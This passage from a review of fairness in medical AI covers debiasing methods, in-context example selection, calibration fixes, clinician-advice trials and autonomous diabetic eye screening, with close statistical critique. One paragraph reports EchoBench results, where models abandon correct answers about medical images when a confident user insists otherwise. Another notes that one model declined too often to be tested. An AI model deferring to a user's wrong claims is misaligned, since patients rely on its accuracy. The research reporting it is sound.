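| GREEN, adversarial method | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |

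FairLLaVA reduced five of the six gaps but slightly lowered overall quality. The racial gap on GREEN grew by 2 points. That gap fell from 6.3 to 4.8 when the researchers compared racial groups only within the same age band and sex, so differences in age and sex may explain the increase. The adversarial method was the most extreme case of levelling down, nearly eliminating the age gap on RadGraph-F1 while destroying most of the model's ability to write reports.

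It is harder to tell whether FairLLaVA also levelled down. The age gap narrowed the most, but patients under 45 account for only 87 of the 2,000 test cases for which *FairLLaVA* gives group sizes. If their reports had been the best and had become 14 points worse, the overall score would have fallen by only about 0.6 points. Overall RadGraph-F1 actually fell by 1.3 points, so the overall score is not enough to determine whether the gap closed because the worst-served group gained or because the best-served group lost. Determining this would require each group's scores before and after debiasing.

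The paper's main fairness score makes this problem worse. It divides overall quality by one plus the gap, as ES-AUC does, but it measures the gap in percentage points instead of as a fraction, so a one-point gap halves the score. In the same experiments, a model trained with reweighting scored 24.4 on GREEN, about a third lower than LLaVA-Rad's 35.8. Because its sex gap was almost zero, its equity-scaled score was 23.4, more than twice LLaVA-Rad's 10.9. A developer who relied on this score would choose the reweighted model, which writes much worse reports.

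On PadChest, the Spanish collection, FairLLaVA slightly improved overall quality and slightly narrowed the gaps by age and sex. The age gap on GREEN fell from 31.5 to 30.5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the bootstrap intervals on MIMIC-CXR are wide, and the racial comparison there includes only 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian patients. The code is public, but no independent team seems to have repeated the work.

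The researchers also checked whether removing group information had erased real differences in disease. Findings present in at least 70% of a group's radiologist reports usually appeared about as often in the generated reports. Fluid around the lungs, for example, appeared in 82% of radiologists' reports for women and 84% of the generated ones. This result is reassuring but limited, because the model is unlikely to omit a finding that appears in most patients' reports. A more demanding test would use uncommon diseases whose rates differ between groups, such as sarcoidosis.

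## Changing prompts and examples instead of the model

A hospital that uses a commercial model such as GPT or Gemini can't debias it during training because it doesn't have access to the model's weights. The hospital can still change the prompt, the documents its software looks up, and how it handles the model's scores. These changes cost little, but most of the evidence for them comes from small tests.

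### Labelled examples in the prompt

A prompt for in-context learning might contain several photographs of moles, each labeled "benign" or "malignant", followed by an unlabeled photograph of the patient's mole. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples don't affect later prompts.

Xu and colleagues studied how such examples affect different patient groups, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In one task, the models judged whether a skin lesion was malignant. The photographs showed biopsy-confirmed lesions on the lightest skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and the darkest (V and VI), with 311 available as examples and 104 for testing. About a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant. In the other task, the models checked CheXpert X-rays for pneumothorax, with 400 patients available as examples and 100 for testing. Half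 the patients were women, and half of each sex had pneumothorax.

When the researchers raised the share of malignant lesions among the examples, the models called more of the test lesions malignant, nearly in proportion. The researchers then kept the number of examples constant but gave the two groups different disease rates. Most models' predictions also reflected this difference. The share of lesions they called malignant differed by up to 30 percentage points between light and dark skin. On X-rays, the largest difference between the sexes was about 10 points.

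Suppose a dermatologist builds a prompt from 20 memorable cases, and most of the cases on dark skin are cancers. Two new patients, one with dark skin and one with light skin, have lesions with a feature that is twice as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones. If a model treated the examples as a fair sample of patients, it would estimate each patient's chance of cancer as follows.

| | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
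|---|---|---|
| Malignant examples | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Starting odds of malignancy | 2:8 | 8:2 |
| Odds after the feature (likelihood ratio 2) | 4:8 | 16:2 |
| Probability of malignancy | 33% | 89% |

If a quarter of lesions in both groups are really malignant, the correct probability is 40% for both patients. If the examples were reversed, the patient with dark skin would get the 33% probability, and a doctor might dismiss a cancer.

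Xu and colleagues advise matching the disease rates in the examples to those of real patients, overall and within each group. This is difficult for uncommon diseases. If 5% of each group is ill, a prompt needs 20 examples per group to include one ill patient at the right rate.

The effect was probably larger on skin photographs because the models could identify a patient's skin type from them very accurately. They were much worse at identifying sex from an X-ray, even when given up to 50 examples. But recognition does not fully explain the effect, because GPT-4o was better than the other models at identifying sex yet less likely to associate it with pneumothorax. Xu and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that safety training might discourage such associations, but they had not tested this.

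### Differences that remain after matching the rates

Matching the disease rates did not remove all the differences. Without examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often on light and dark skin. With examples that had the same malignancy rate in both groups, it did so about 10 points more often on dark skin. Gemini's difference without examples was about 20 points in the same direction, and the examples reduced it only modestly. Prevalence cannot justify either difference, because the test lesions were equally likely to be malignant in both groups. On X-rays, GPT-4o and Gemini showed little difference between the sexes, however many examples they received. Claude was left out of this experiment because it declined to answer too often.

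Adding examples also raised GPT-4o's F1 score for dark skin and lowered it for light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both equally. A hospital that added photographs of dark skin might therefore see better results for patients with dark skin and wrongly credit the choice of photographs.

The F1 result is uncertain because each group had only about 12 malignant test images, so one image changes the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. The researchers argued in their reply to reviewers that sample size matters less for the other experiments, which measure how often a model gives an answer, not whether it is right. This is reasonable, since the test images stayed the same while the examples changed. But the researchers repeated each experiment only three times, and some of the trends were not statistically significant.

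### Choosing balanced examples

In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) attribute unequal results mainly to examples that over-represent some groups. Their method, FADS, sorts the labelled cases into 64 clusters of similar cases. It keeps the clusters with the most even mix of, for instance, ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. For each new patient, it selects the two most similar cases from each of those four categories.

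The researchers tested FADS with Qwen2.5-VL on the Harvard eye scans, using eight examples per prompt. Each gap in the table is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Choice of examples | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
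| Most similar to the patient | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| From eight random clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 6.0 |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Of the ways of choosing examples, FADS has the smallest average gap, but only by 0.3 points, and it has the largest racial gap. Its lead depends on the ethnicity gap, and a test set of 1,000 probably includes only about 40 Hispanic patients. One more misdiagnosis among them could change the average gap by 0.8 points, which is more than FADS's lead.

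Li and colleagues support their explanation with a correlation of 0.67 between the imbalance in the examples and the size of the gap. Ethnicity was the least balanced attribute, but it also had the largest gap when the prompt contained no examples, so imbalance in the examples cannot be the only cause. They also report that the racial gap with FADS fell from 36.5 to 21.5 points when the pool of candidate examples doubled. But the gap also fell from 34.9 to 23.3 points when the prompt contained no examples, and the size of the pool cannot affect such a prompt.

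Another table in the paper lists FADS's racial gap with eight examples as 4.2 points instead of 7.1. Every figure in that row matches the "most similar" row above, so this is probably a copying error. The evidence that FADS improves on random selection is therefore weak.

Experiments on everyday photographs suggest that the sex of the people shown in the examples affects some tasks but not others. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) reports tests of six open models. In one test, where the models had to choose "his" or "her", MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. But when models answered questions about a picture, the sex of the people in the examples made almost no difference.

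Diagnosis is more like answering a question than choosing a pronoun. This and the GPT-4o results on skin suggest that which groups appear in the examples may matter less than which diagnoses accompany each group. Xiang and colleagues found that choosing the most similar examples reproduced the excess of men in their pool of photographs, and that balancing the pool only partly corrected the resulting bias.

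### Correcting the model's confidence

A hospital can also keep the same examples and adjust the model's output probabilities. *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, by Shen, Szeto and colleagues, introduces a correction called CALIN, which first measures how the model answers without an image. After the examples, CALIN prompts the model to say whether "an arbitrary fundus" (the back of an eye) shows glaucoma. The researchers assume that the model should answer yes and no with equal probability, since it has no image to judge.

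Suppose the model instead gives 80% for yes and 20% for no. CALIN divides the model's later probabilities by these figures and applies a softmax function to the results. If a real image gets 80% for yes, both results are 1 and the corrected probability is 50%. If an image gets 95%, the results are 1.19 and 0.25, and the corrected probability is 72%. CALIN repeats the question for "a male" and "a female" to calculate a correction for each group, and pulls unusual corrections toward the overall one.

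The researchers tested CALIN with GPT-4o-mini and four examples per prompt. Calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows results before and after the correction, with errors and gaps in percentage points.

| Images | Test patients | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 364 | 78.3% → 78.6% | 19.1 → 6.0 | 4.8 → 1.5 | 19.4 → 9.5 |
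| Skin | 1,062 | 74.8% → 74.8% | 23.7 → 2.7 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 30.3 → 3.1 |
| Chest X-ray | 1,062 | 66.4% → 68.6% | 28.1 → 17.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 23.3 → 1.6 |

The calibration errors fell substantially, and accuracy did not fall. But a small gap in calibration error between groups does not mean that the probabilities are right for each group. Suppose a model is correct for 92% of younger patients and 61% of older ones, and is always 98% confident. Its calibration errors are 6 and 37 points, a gap of 31. If it were always 75% confident, the errors would be 17 and 14 points, a gap of only 3. It would then be underconfident about younger patients and still overconfident about older ones. These figures are invented, but they closely resemble the published results for skin. Shen and colleagues report the gaps but not each group's own error, so the benefit to patients is unclear.

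CALIN also rests on the doubtful assumption that a model should put the chance of illness at 50% when it has no image. If a disease affects 1% of one group and 4% of another, an accurate model without an image should give those probabilities. CALIN would remove this valid prior along with any stereotype.

The results may also depend on the four examples, which the researchers drew at random for each dataset. On skin images, the overall correction alone left the calibration error at 22.6 points, and the group corrections alone cut accuracy to 64.9%. Only the combination worked well, so it needs testing with other examples and models. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply.

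### Naming the patient's group

Yang and colleagues added the patient's demographic group to CheXzero's prompts, so that the model compared an X-ray with "The female patient has pneumonia" and its negation. This narrowed the gaps between groups for lung opacity and "no finding", but not for pneumonia. They call the results complex and say more analysis is needed.

The inconsistency may arise because a dual encoder's diagnosis depends on the difference between the two prompts' vectors. An equal change to both vectors cancels out, so adding the word "female" affects the diagnosis only if it changes one vector more than the other, which can vary by disease. The new prompts shift each group's scores, much like setting a separate cut-off for each group, but the hospital cannot choose the size of the shift.

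For generative models, the evidence is no more encouraging. Bhagwat and colleagues found no significant benefit from stating a patient's true skin type.

### Deleting the patient's identity

Deleting a patient's demographic details from the prompt may prevent the stereotyped responses that identity swaps reveal, but it has to be done carefully. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. For some models, a prompt with the fields "Sex: Not stated" and "Race/Ethnicity: Not stated" produced different recommendations from a prompt without those fields. A hospital that blanks out the entries but leaves their headings may therefore still influence the model.

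Deleting race or sex would also have helped little in this experiment, because stating them shifted the average ratings of matters such as urgency and prognosis by less than 6% of one step on the scale. The affected groups varied by model. GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients, and Gemini did so for Black patients. The study did not check which recommendations were correct.

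Deleting demographic details from a prompt does not remove what the image reveals. The models in Xu and colleagues' study identified skin type from photographs without any text about it, and researchers have used probes to find demographic information in the vectors of X-rays. *AdFair-CLIP* adds indirect evidence from training, since its adversarial method worked better on image and text vectors together than on image vectors alone. The researchers interpret this as a sign that pairing images with reports can carry identity information even when the reports do not state it.

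Removing age or sex can also discard useful medical evidence. In Wong's headache case, hiding the patient's sex might have made the referrals more equal, but it would have hidden a risk factor for intracranial hypertension. Removing only race is less drastic, but it has the general drawbacks of race-blind models.

### Fairness instructions and retrieved documents

Some systems search a medical library for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Up-to-date documents might correct a model's errors about race, but the patient's identity can also affect which documents the search retrieves. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, added different races and genders to text-only exam questions and compared the retrieved documents. In one test, the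 overlap was 68%, or about 12 documents in common when two versions each retrieve 15. The study did not measure how much a harmless rewording would change the results, so identity may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers also tried several ways to reduce bias. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of questions. The gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups.

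| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 18.7% | 13 points |
| Prompt that discourages reliance on identity | 21.0% | 11 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.5% | 10 points |
| Checking the answer against other identities | 21.3% | 9 points |
| Majority vote across identities | 22.9% | 7 points |

All of these methods scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Tests on a system this inaccurate cannot show whether a fairness instruction would help in a hospital.

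In the majority-vote method, the program asks the same question with up to 12 combinations of race and gender and keeps the most common answer. The remaining 7-point gap is puzzling, because it would have to be zero if every version of a question received that answer. The vote would also override legitimate differences. If a drug were unsafe only for women, the versions describing men and non-binary people could outvote the correct answer for a woman.

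Other evidence on instructions is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, concluded that prompt engineering "showed promise". But telling GPT-4 to avoid bias made it over-represent women and Black patients. Step-by-step prompting appeared to work in Horiuchi and colleagues' radiology experiment, though the result could be due to chance.

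### Why these remedies are fragile

A prompt that works for one task may fail for another. Naming the group helped CheXzero with lung opacity but not pneumonia, and balanced examples created a difference in GPT-4o's answers about skin but not about X-rays. Results may also depend on how the prompt is worded. Xu and colleagues said that other phrasings produced the same general trends in internal tests, but did not test this systematically. Saravi and colleagues used only one prompt template.

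The model itself can also change. Shen and colleagues warn that updates to GPT may alter their results, and a hospital may not control when its provider makes them. Switching providers could have an even larger effect. In the dental study, the three models' diagnoses of the same X-rays agreed only slightly more often than by chance, so the choice of model affected the output more than any demographic label did.

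A hospital would need to test its exact combination of model, prompt and examples on its own patients, with and without the change meant to reduce bias, and repeat the test after every update. Reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the rate of missed diagnoses can take about 900 ill patients per group. Many hospitals that cannot retrain a model will also have too few patients to tell whether a new prompt has made it fairer.

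## Clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes

A model's accuracy gap between demographic groups can shrink or grow by the time it affects patients, because doctors may correct the model's errors, copy them or ignore its good advice. Most of the experiments described here used image-only classifiers or text-only language models. The experiments are still relevant to vision-language models because they test how doctors respond to advice, but the effects may differ in size.

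### An evenly accurate classifier and a wider gap

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Each doctor offered up to three diagnoses, then saw an image-only classifier's suggestion and could revise the list. The classifier diagnosed only 47% of the images correctly, but its accuracy was about the same across skin tones.

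Without help, dermatologists listed the right diagnosis for 38% of images and primary-care doctors for 19%. Both groups were 3 or 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6) than on lighter skin. On the eight main diseases, the classifier's suggestions raised the share of correct first choices from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But the gap between light and dark skin widened by 5 points among primary-care doctors, while it did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

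Diagnosis probably improved on dark skin too, even though the gap widened. If a third of the images showed dark skin, an average gain of 9 points and a gap that widened by 5 imply that primary-care doctors gained about 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin. Someone who judged the classifier only by the gap would reject it, even though patients with dark skin would be better off with it.

An audit of the classifier alone would not have revealed this effect. Groh and colleagues suggest that the classifier prompted doctors to consider more diseases, and that generalists were less able to rule them out on dark skin. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

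Doctors were more likely to adopt a classifier's wrong suggestion when their own diagnoses were also wrong. They replaced a correct first choice with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists moved a wrong suggestion to the top of the list 10% of the time and primary-care doctors 14%. Doctors misdiagnose conditions more often on dark skin, so a classifier's errors could do more harm to patients with dark skin even if the errors are equally common on all skin tones.

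The design of the screen affected doctors' accuracy about as much as the classifier did. Dermatologists' first choices were 12 percentage points less accurate, and primary-care doctors' 7 points less accurate, when the button for making the classifier's suggestion the first choice was at the bottom instead of the top. Unlike in a clinic, doctors in the experiment saw a single photograph without a medical history and learned the right answer after each case.

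### The same advice about different patients

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading from the same script. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They then received advice from GPT-4, which worked only from text, and could change their answers.

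| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. But each group had only 25 physicians, so their data can't rule out a moderate effect on bias. If individual improvements had a standard deviation of 0.7 questions, the 95% interval for the difference in improvement between groups would be about ±10 percentage points. Each group also saw only one actor, so the physicians may have responded to differences in acting as well as to race and sex.

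For the first two questions, all the physicians received the same prepared advice, so the experiment mainly tested whether they accept it equally readily for different patients. It is less informative about models whose advice changes with the patient's identity, as the advice from Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4-mini did in Wong's headache case.

### Deliberately biased advice

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how advice that does depend on identity affects decisions, in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They trained GPT-2, an early text-only model, to recommend the police more often for Black or Muslim men in a mental-health crisis. The 438 clinicians in the experiment read summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, with the men's race and religion assigned at random, and chose between sending medical help and calling the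 police.

Clinicians without AI advice showed no significant bias. Among those who received the biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25). At that ratio, clinicians who called the police for 30% of white men would call them for 40% of Black men. The effect was almost identical in 516 people without clinical training, so medical experience did little to reduce it.

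For another group of clinicians, the biased model flagged a risk of violence but did not recommend an action. The odds ratio for Black men in this group was 1.12 (interval 0.76 to 1.65). Adam and colleagues conclude that flags allowed clinicians to keep their unbiased judgment. That conclusion is uncertain for race, because a direct comparison of the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.25.

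The evidence is clearer that clinicians followed flags less than recommendations. A recommendation from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they would, while a flag had no detectable effect. Flags from the unbiased model also had less effect, multiplying the odds by 1.6, compared with 2.7 for recommendations. A hospital that switches to flags may therefore reduce the harm from a biased model but also lose some of the benefit of an accurate one.

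Explaining a model's output may not protect patients either. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes a randomized experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate predictions with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

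Doctors can also mislead a model. Mehda and colleagues describe EchoBench, a test in which a confident user insists on a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant commercial model but now an old one, abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials. Specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med did so in more than 95%, although in some of these cases the model had failed to follow instructions. Claims of authority, such as being a senior physician, misled models most often. If doctors more often dismiss real symptoms in one patient group, a model that adopts their view will fail to correct the error where that group most needs it.

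### Vision-language models in eye clinics

DeepDR-LLM combines an image-analysis program with a language model. *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* reports that primary-care doctors identified diabetic eye disease that needed referral with 81.0% accuracy on their own and 92.3% accuracy when they used the system.

*An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, August 2025) reports a randomized trial of EyeFM, a vision-language model trained on 14.5 million eye images and accompanying clinical text. In the trial, 16 ophthalmologists at a Chinese screening center examined 668 patients with or without EyeFM's help, according to a summary in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026).

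| | Without EyeFM | With EyeFM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 75.4% | 92.2% |
| Patient followed self-care advice | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| Patient followed referral advice | 20.2% | 33.7% |

The EyeFM results are much better evidence of clinical benefit than an accuracy test on stored images, because they come from real consultations and include what patients did afterwards. Even with EyeFM, about two-thirds of patients did not follow the referral advice, so many correct diagnoses may not have led to treatment.

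Ashraf and colleagues point out that the patients were mostly middle-aged and came from one center, and that nobody has tested whether the benefit extends to other ethnic groups and health systems. The trial had only about eight ophthalmologists in each arm, which is enough to show a large average benefit but too few to compare small patient groups reliably, because one unusually good or bad doctor could strongly affect the result. The trial did not follow patients long enough to measure any effect on their sight.

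### Who gets an eye exam

The clearest evidence that AI can change who receives care comes from autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease. These systems use only images and are simpler than vision-language models. A staff member photographs the back of the patient's eye during an ordinary clinic visit, and the software gives a result without a doctor's review.

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices any symptoms, so patients need regular exams, but many never make the separate trip to an eye specialist. According to *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management*, patients on Medicaid have more trouble getting eye appointments than those with private insurance. Only 20% of federally funded community health centers have an eye specialist on site.

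Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in the ACCESS trial, described in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or education and a referral to an eye specialist. Before the trial, 38% of the Black participants and 7% of the white participants had never had an eye exam. Wolf and colleagues found that much of this difference was associated with how long participants had had diabetes.

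All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. The published counts can also be compared by race and insurance, but one denominator in each breakdown may be too high by one because one person in the referral group dropped out of the analysis.

| | Exam completed after referral | Exam completed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 of 32 (31%) | 26 of 26 |
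| White | 6 of 42 (14%) | 44 of 44 |
| Hispanic | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Asian | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| On Medicaid | 8 of 40 (20%) | 37 of 37 |

Every group benefited greatly, and everyone in the AI group had an exam. In the referral group, Black participants completed exams more often than white participants, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore did not close a gap that disadvantaged Black participants. It is strong evidence that screening at the clinic reaches everyone who comes there, but weaker evidence that such screening reduces racial inequality.

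The second main result needs more caution. Wolf and colleagues report that 64% of the AI group and 22% of the referral group "followed through" with a visit to an eye specialist. The 22% covers everyone in the referral group, but the 64% covers only the 25 people who had just learned from the AI that they had eye disease, which gave them a stronger reason to go.

Many of those results were false alarms. A retina specialist reviewed the AI group's images and estimated that the system had detected every case of disease and correctly cleared 78.9% of healthy participants. With 25 abnormal results among 81 people, those rates imply 10 true cases and 15 false alarms. The 18 exams in the referral group found no disease. If about one in eight people in that group had disease, as in the AI group, most of their cases probably went undetected.

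Inequality can also reappear after the exam. The nine people who did not see a specialist after an abnormal result were more likely to be Black and on Medicaid, though the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which 51.5% of patients went to their referral appointment when the AI gave them an immediate result, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human reading. Men were more likely to go than women.

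### Clinics that adopted the system

Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, studied a much larger population, more than 17,000 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins primary-care clinics. They compared clinics that introduced autonomous screening between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that did not. The table shows the share of patients who had an eye exam that year, by AI or an ophthalmologist.

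| | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Language other than English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, exam rates rose 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others. Black patients benefited most clearly. With the changes at the other clinics subtracted, their rate rose about 7 points more than white patients' did, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 12 points.

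Black and white patients at the AI clinics had almost the same exam rate in 2019, so screening created a difference in favor of Black patients. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients with type 2 diabetes are more likely than white patients to develop diabetic eye disease, so a higher exam rate for them may be fairer than an equal one.

Some of the other claims about equity depend on very few people. Huang and colleagues highlight a 19-point rise among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients at the AI clinics, but this was a change from 4 of 15 patients in 2019 to 6 of 13 in 2021. The exam rate for patients who preferred a language other than English hardly rose, but with 112 to 130 such patients, the true change could have been a large rise or a large fall.

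The study was also not randomized, and the AI clinics may have had more motivated staff or recovered faster from the pandemic. The study measured exams rather than treatment or sight, and Huang and colleagues recommend that future research measure how many patients see an ophthalmologist after a positive result.

### When access matters more than accuracy

A screening system can reduce inequality even if it is less accurate for the disadvantaged group, because an exam that never takes place detects nothing. The share of all ill patients whom a program finds is

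share found = share examined × sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of examined ill patients whom the test detects. Suppose groups J and K each have 1,000 people with diabetic eye disease. Specialists examine 50% of group J and 25% of group K, and detect the disease in 90% of the people they examine in each group. A new system examines 90% of each group but is less accurate for group K.

| | Group J | Group K | Difference |
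|---|---|---|---|
| Found by specialists | 50% × 90% = 450 | 25% × 90% = 225 | 225 |
| Found by the AI system | 90% × 88% = 792 | 90% × 80% = 720 | 72 |

The system finds more disease in both groups and reduces the difference between them by two-thirds, but an audit of its accuracy would show an 8-point gap where there was none before. If specialists already examined 95% of group K, they would find 855 cases, and replacing them with the system would leave more people in that group undiagnosed.

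The AI system also wrongly gives a healthy result to 180 ill people in group K, compared with 25 for specialists. Those people may ignore later symptoms or skip their next exam, whereas people who have had no exam know they still need one. Improving accuracy for group K therefore remains important even when the system does more good than harm.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, apply the same reasoning to a cheaper handheld camera. Clinics that serve poor, rural and minority patients have been slow to adopt autonomous screening, partly because the original tabletop camera is expensive and takes up space. With the handheld camera, the system detected disease in 81.5% of the patients who had it, compared with 87.2% in an earlier trial of the tabletop version. The handheld version would find more disease overall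 if it reached at least 7% more patients.

That threshold seems easy to meet, but the trial did not measure whether clinics would adopt the camera. The researchers' affiliations also include several companies, among them Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software, and Baxter, which makes the camera.

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by race, ethnicity or sex, but their trial was too small to establish that accuracy was equal. The main analysis included 98 Black participants, of whom about 38 would have had the disease if the rate was 39%, as in the whole sample. With so few cases, the trial could reliably detect a gap in sensitivity between Black patients and others only if it was about 20 percentage points or more.

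### Whether the model works best for people in the worst health

The screening example suggests that equal accuracy is not always the right goal. Researchers at Google developed the HEAL framework to test whether a model works better for groups with worse health. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe four steps:

1. Choose the patient groups and a measure of the model's performance.
2. Measure how much ill health each group has.
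3. Measure the model's performance for each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that performance is better for groups with worse health.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. R is the correlation between good health and model performance across the groups, with its sign reversed, so it is positive if the model performs best for the groups with the worst health. A program then repeatedly resamples the patients and recalculates R. The HEAL metric is the share of repetitions in which R is above zero.

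Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024), in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, applied the framework to a skin-disease classifier using 5,420 cases. The classifier used photographs, demographic details and a short medical history, but was not a vision-language model. They measured ill health by years of life lost when comparing racial groups, and by a measure that also counts years lived with disability when comparing sexes and age groups. The metric was 80.5% by race, 92.1% by sex and 0.0% by age, although for skin cancer alone it was 73.8% by age. The result by age for all conditions was poor because people over 70 have the worst health outcomes from skin conditions other than cancer, but the classifier did not perform best for them.

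With only two groups, such as men and women, R is either 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. The 92.1% therefore means that the classifier was more accurate for the sex with worse health in about 92% of the repetitions, however small the difference was. The metric also depends on the amount of data. A true accuracy advantage of 1 percentage point, estimated with a standard error of 1 point, would typically give a metric of 84%. With four times as many patients, the same advantage would give 98%.

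A developer could also raise the HEAL metric by making a model less accurate for the healthier group. Schaekermann and Horn give an example of two models that are both 75% accurate for a group in poor health, but 70% and 80% accurate, respectively, for a group in better health. The less accurate model scores higher on HEAL. They therefore recommend using the metric together with a Pareto condition, which rejects any change that makes performance worse for any group.

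Unlike ordinary fairness measures, HEAL takes into account how much each group needs the model to work. But Schaekermann and Horn say that it cannot estimate how much a model would reduce health inequality. A model that is very accurate for one group still does not help patients in that group who never get an exam.

### Monitoring systems in use

According to *Fairboard* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,000 AI medical devices, but formal assessments of whether they work equally well across patient groups are rare. *Fairboard* tested 18 open brain-tumor models on scans from 648 patients. Differences between patients explained more of the variation in performance than differences between models did, and clinical factors such as tumor grade were especially important. Hospitals therefore need to record disease severity as well as demographics, or they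 may mistake the effects of one for the effects of the other.

Huang and colleagues' figures come from a system in routine use and cover many patient groups, but they show who had an exam, not how often the system was wrong for each group. Error rates are harder to measure because hospitals usually investigate only the patients whom a system flags. If the system clears someone who is ill, the error may go undetected for years.

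A hospital could look for missed cases by giving full exams to a random sample of the patients the system clears. Suppose the system clears 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 20 are ill in the first group and 40 in the second. Checking 200 from each group would find about 4 missed cases in the first and 8 in the second, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Hospitals would need to check many more patients or combine their results.

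Monitoring should also count patients without a usable result, because comparisons of accuracy leave them out. In the handheld-camera trial, Abràmoff and colleagues could not fully analyze 21 of 131 participants aged 65 and over (16%), compared with 31 of 488 younger ones (6%). *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* gives hospital leaders procedures for assessing a system's effect on equity.

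A model can be less accurate for a group without being told who belongs to it, so a design that excludes demographic information is weak evidence of fairness. Some companies still rely on a system's design as evidence. For example, Skin Analytics claims in its *NHS Equalities and Health Inequalities Impact Assessment* that its skin-lesion tool does not discriminate because it uses only a magnified image of the skin and no demographic information. Error rates for each skin tone would be much better evidence.

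### Legal duties and reporting standards

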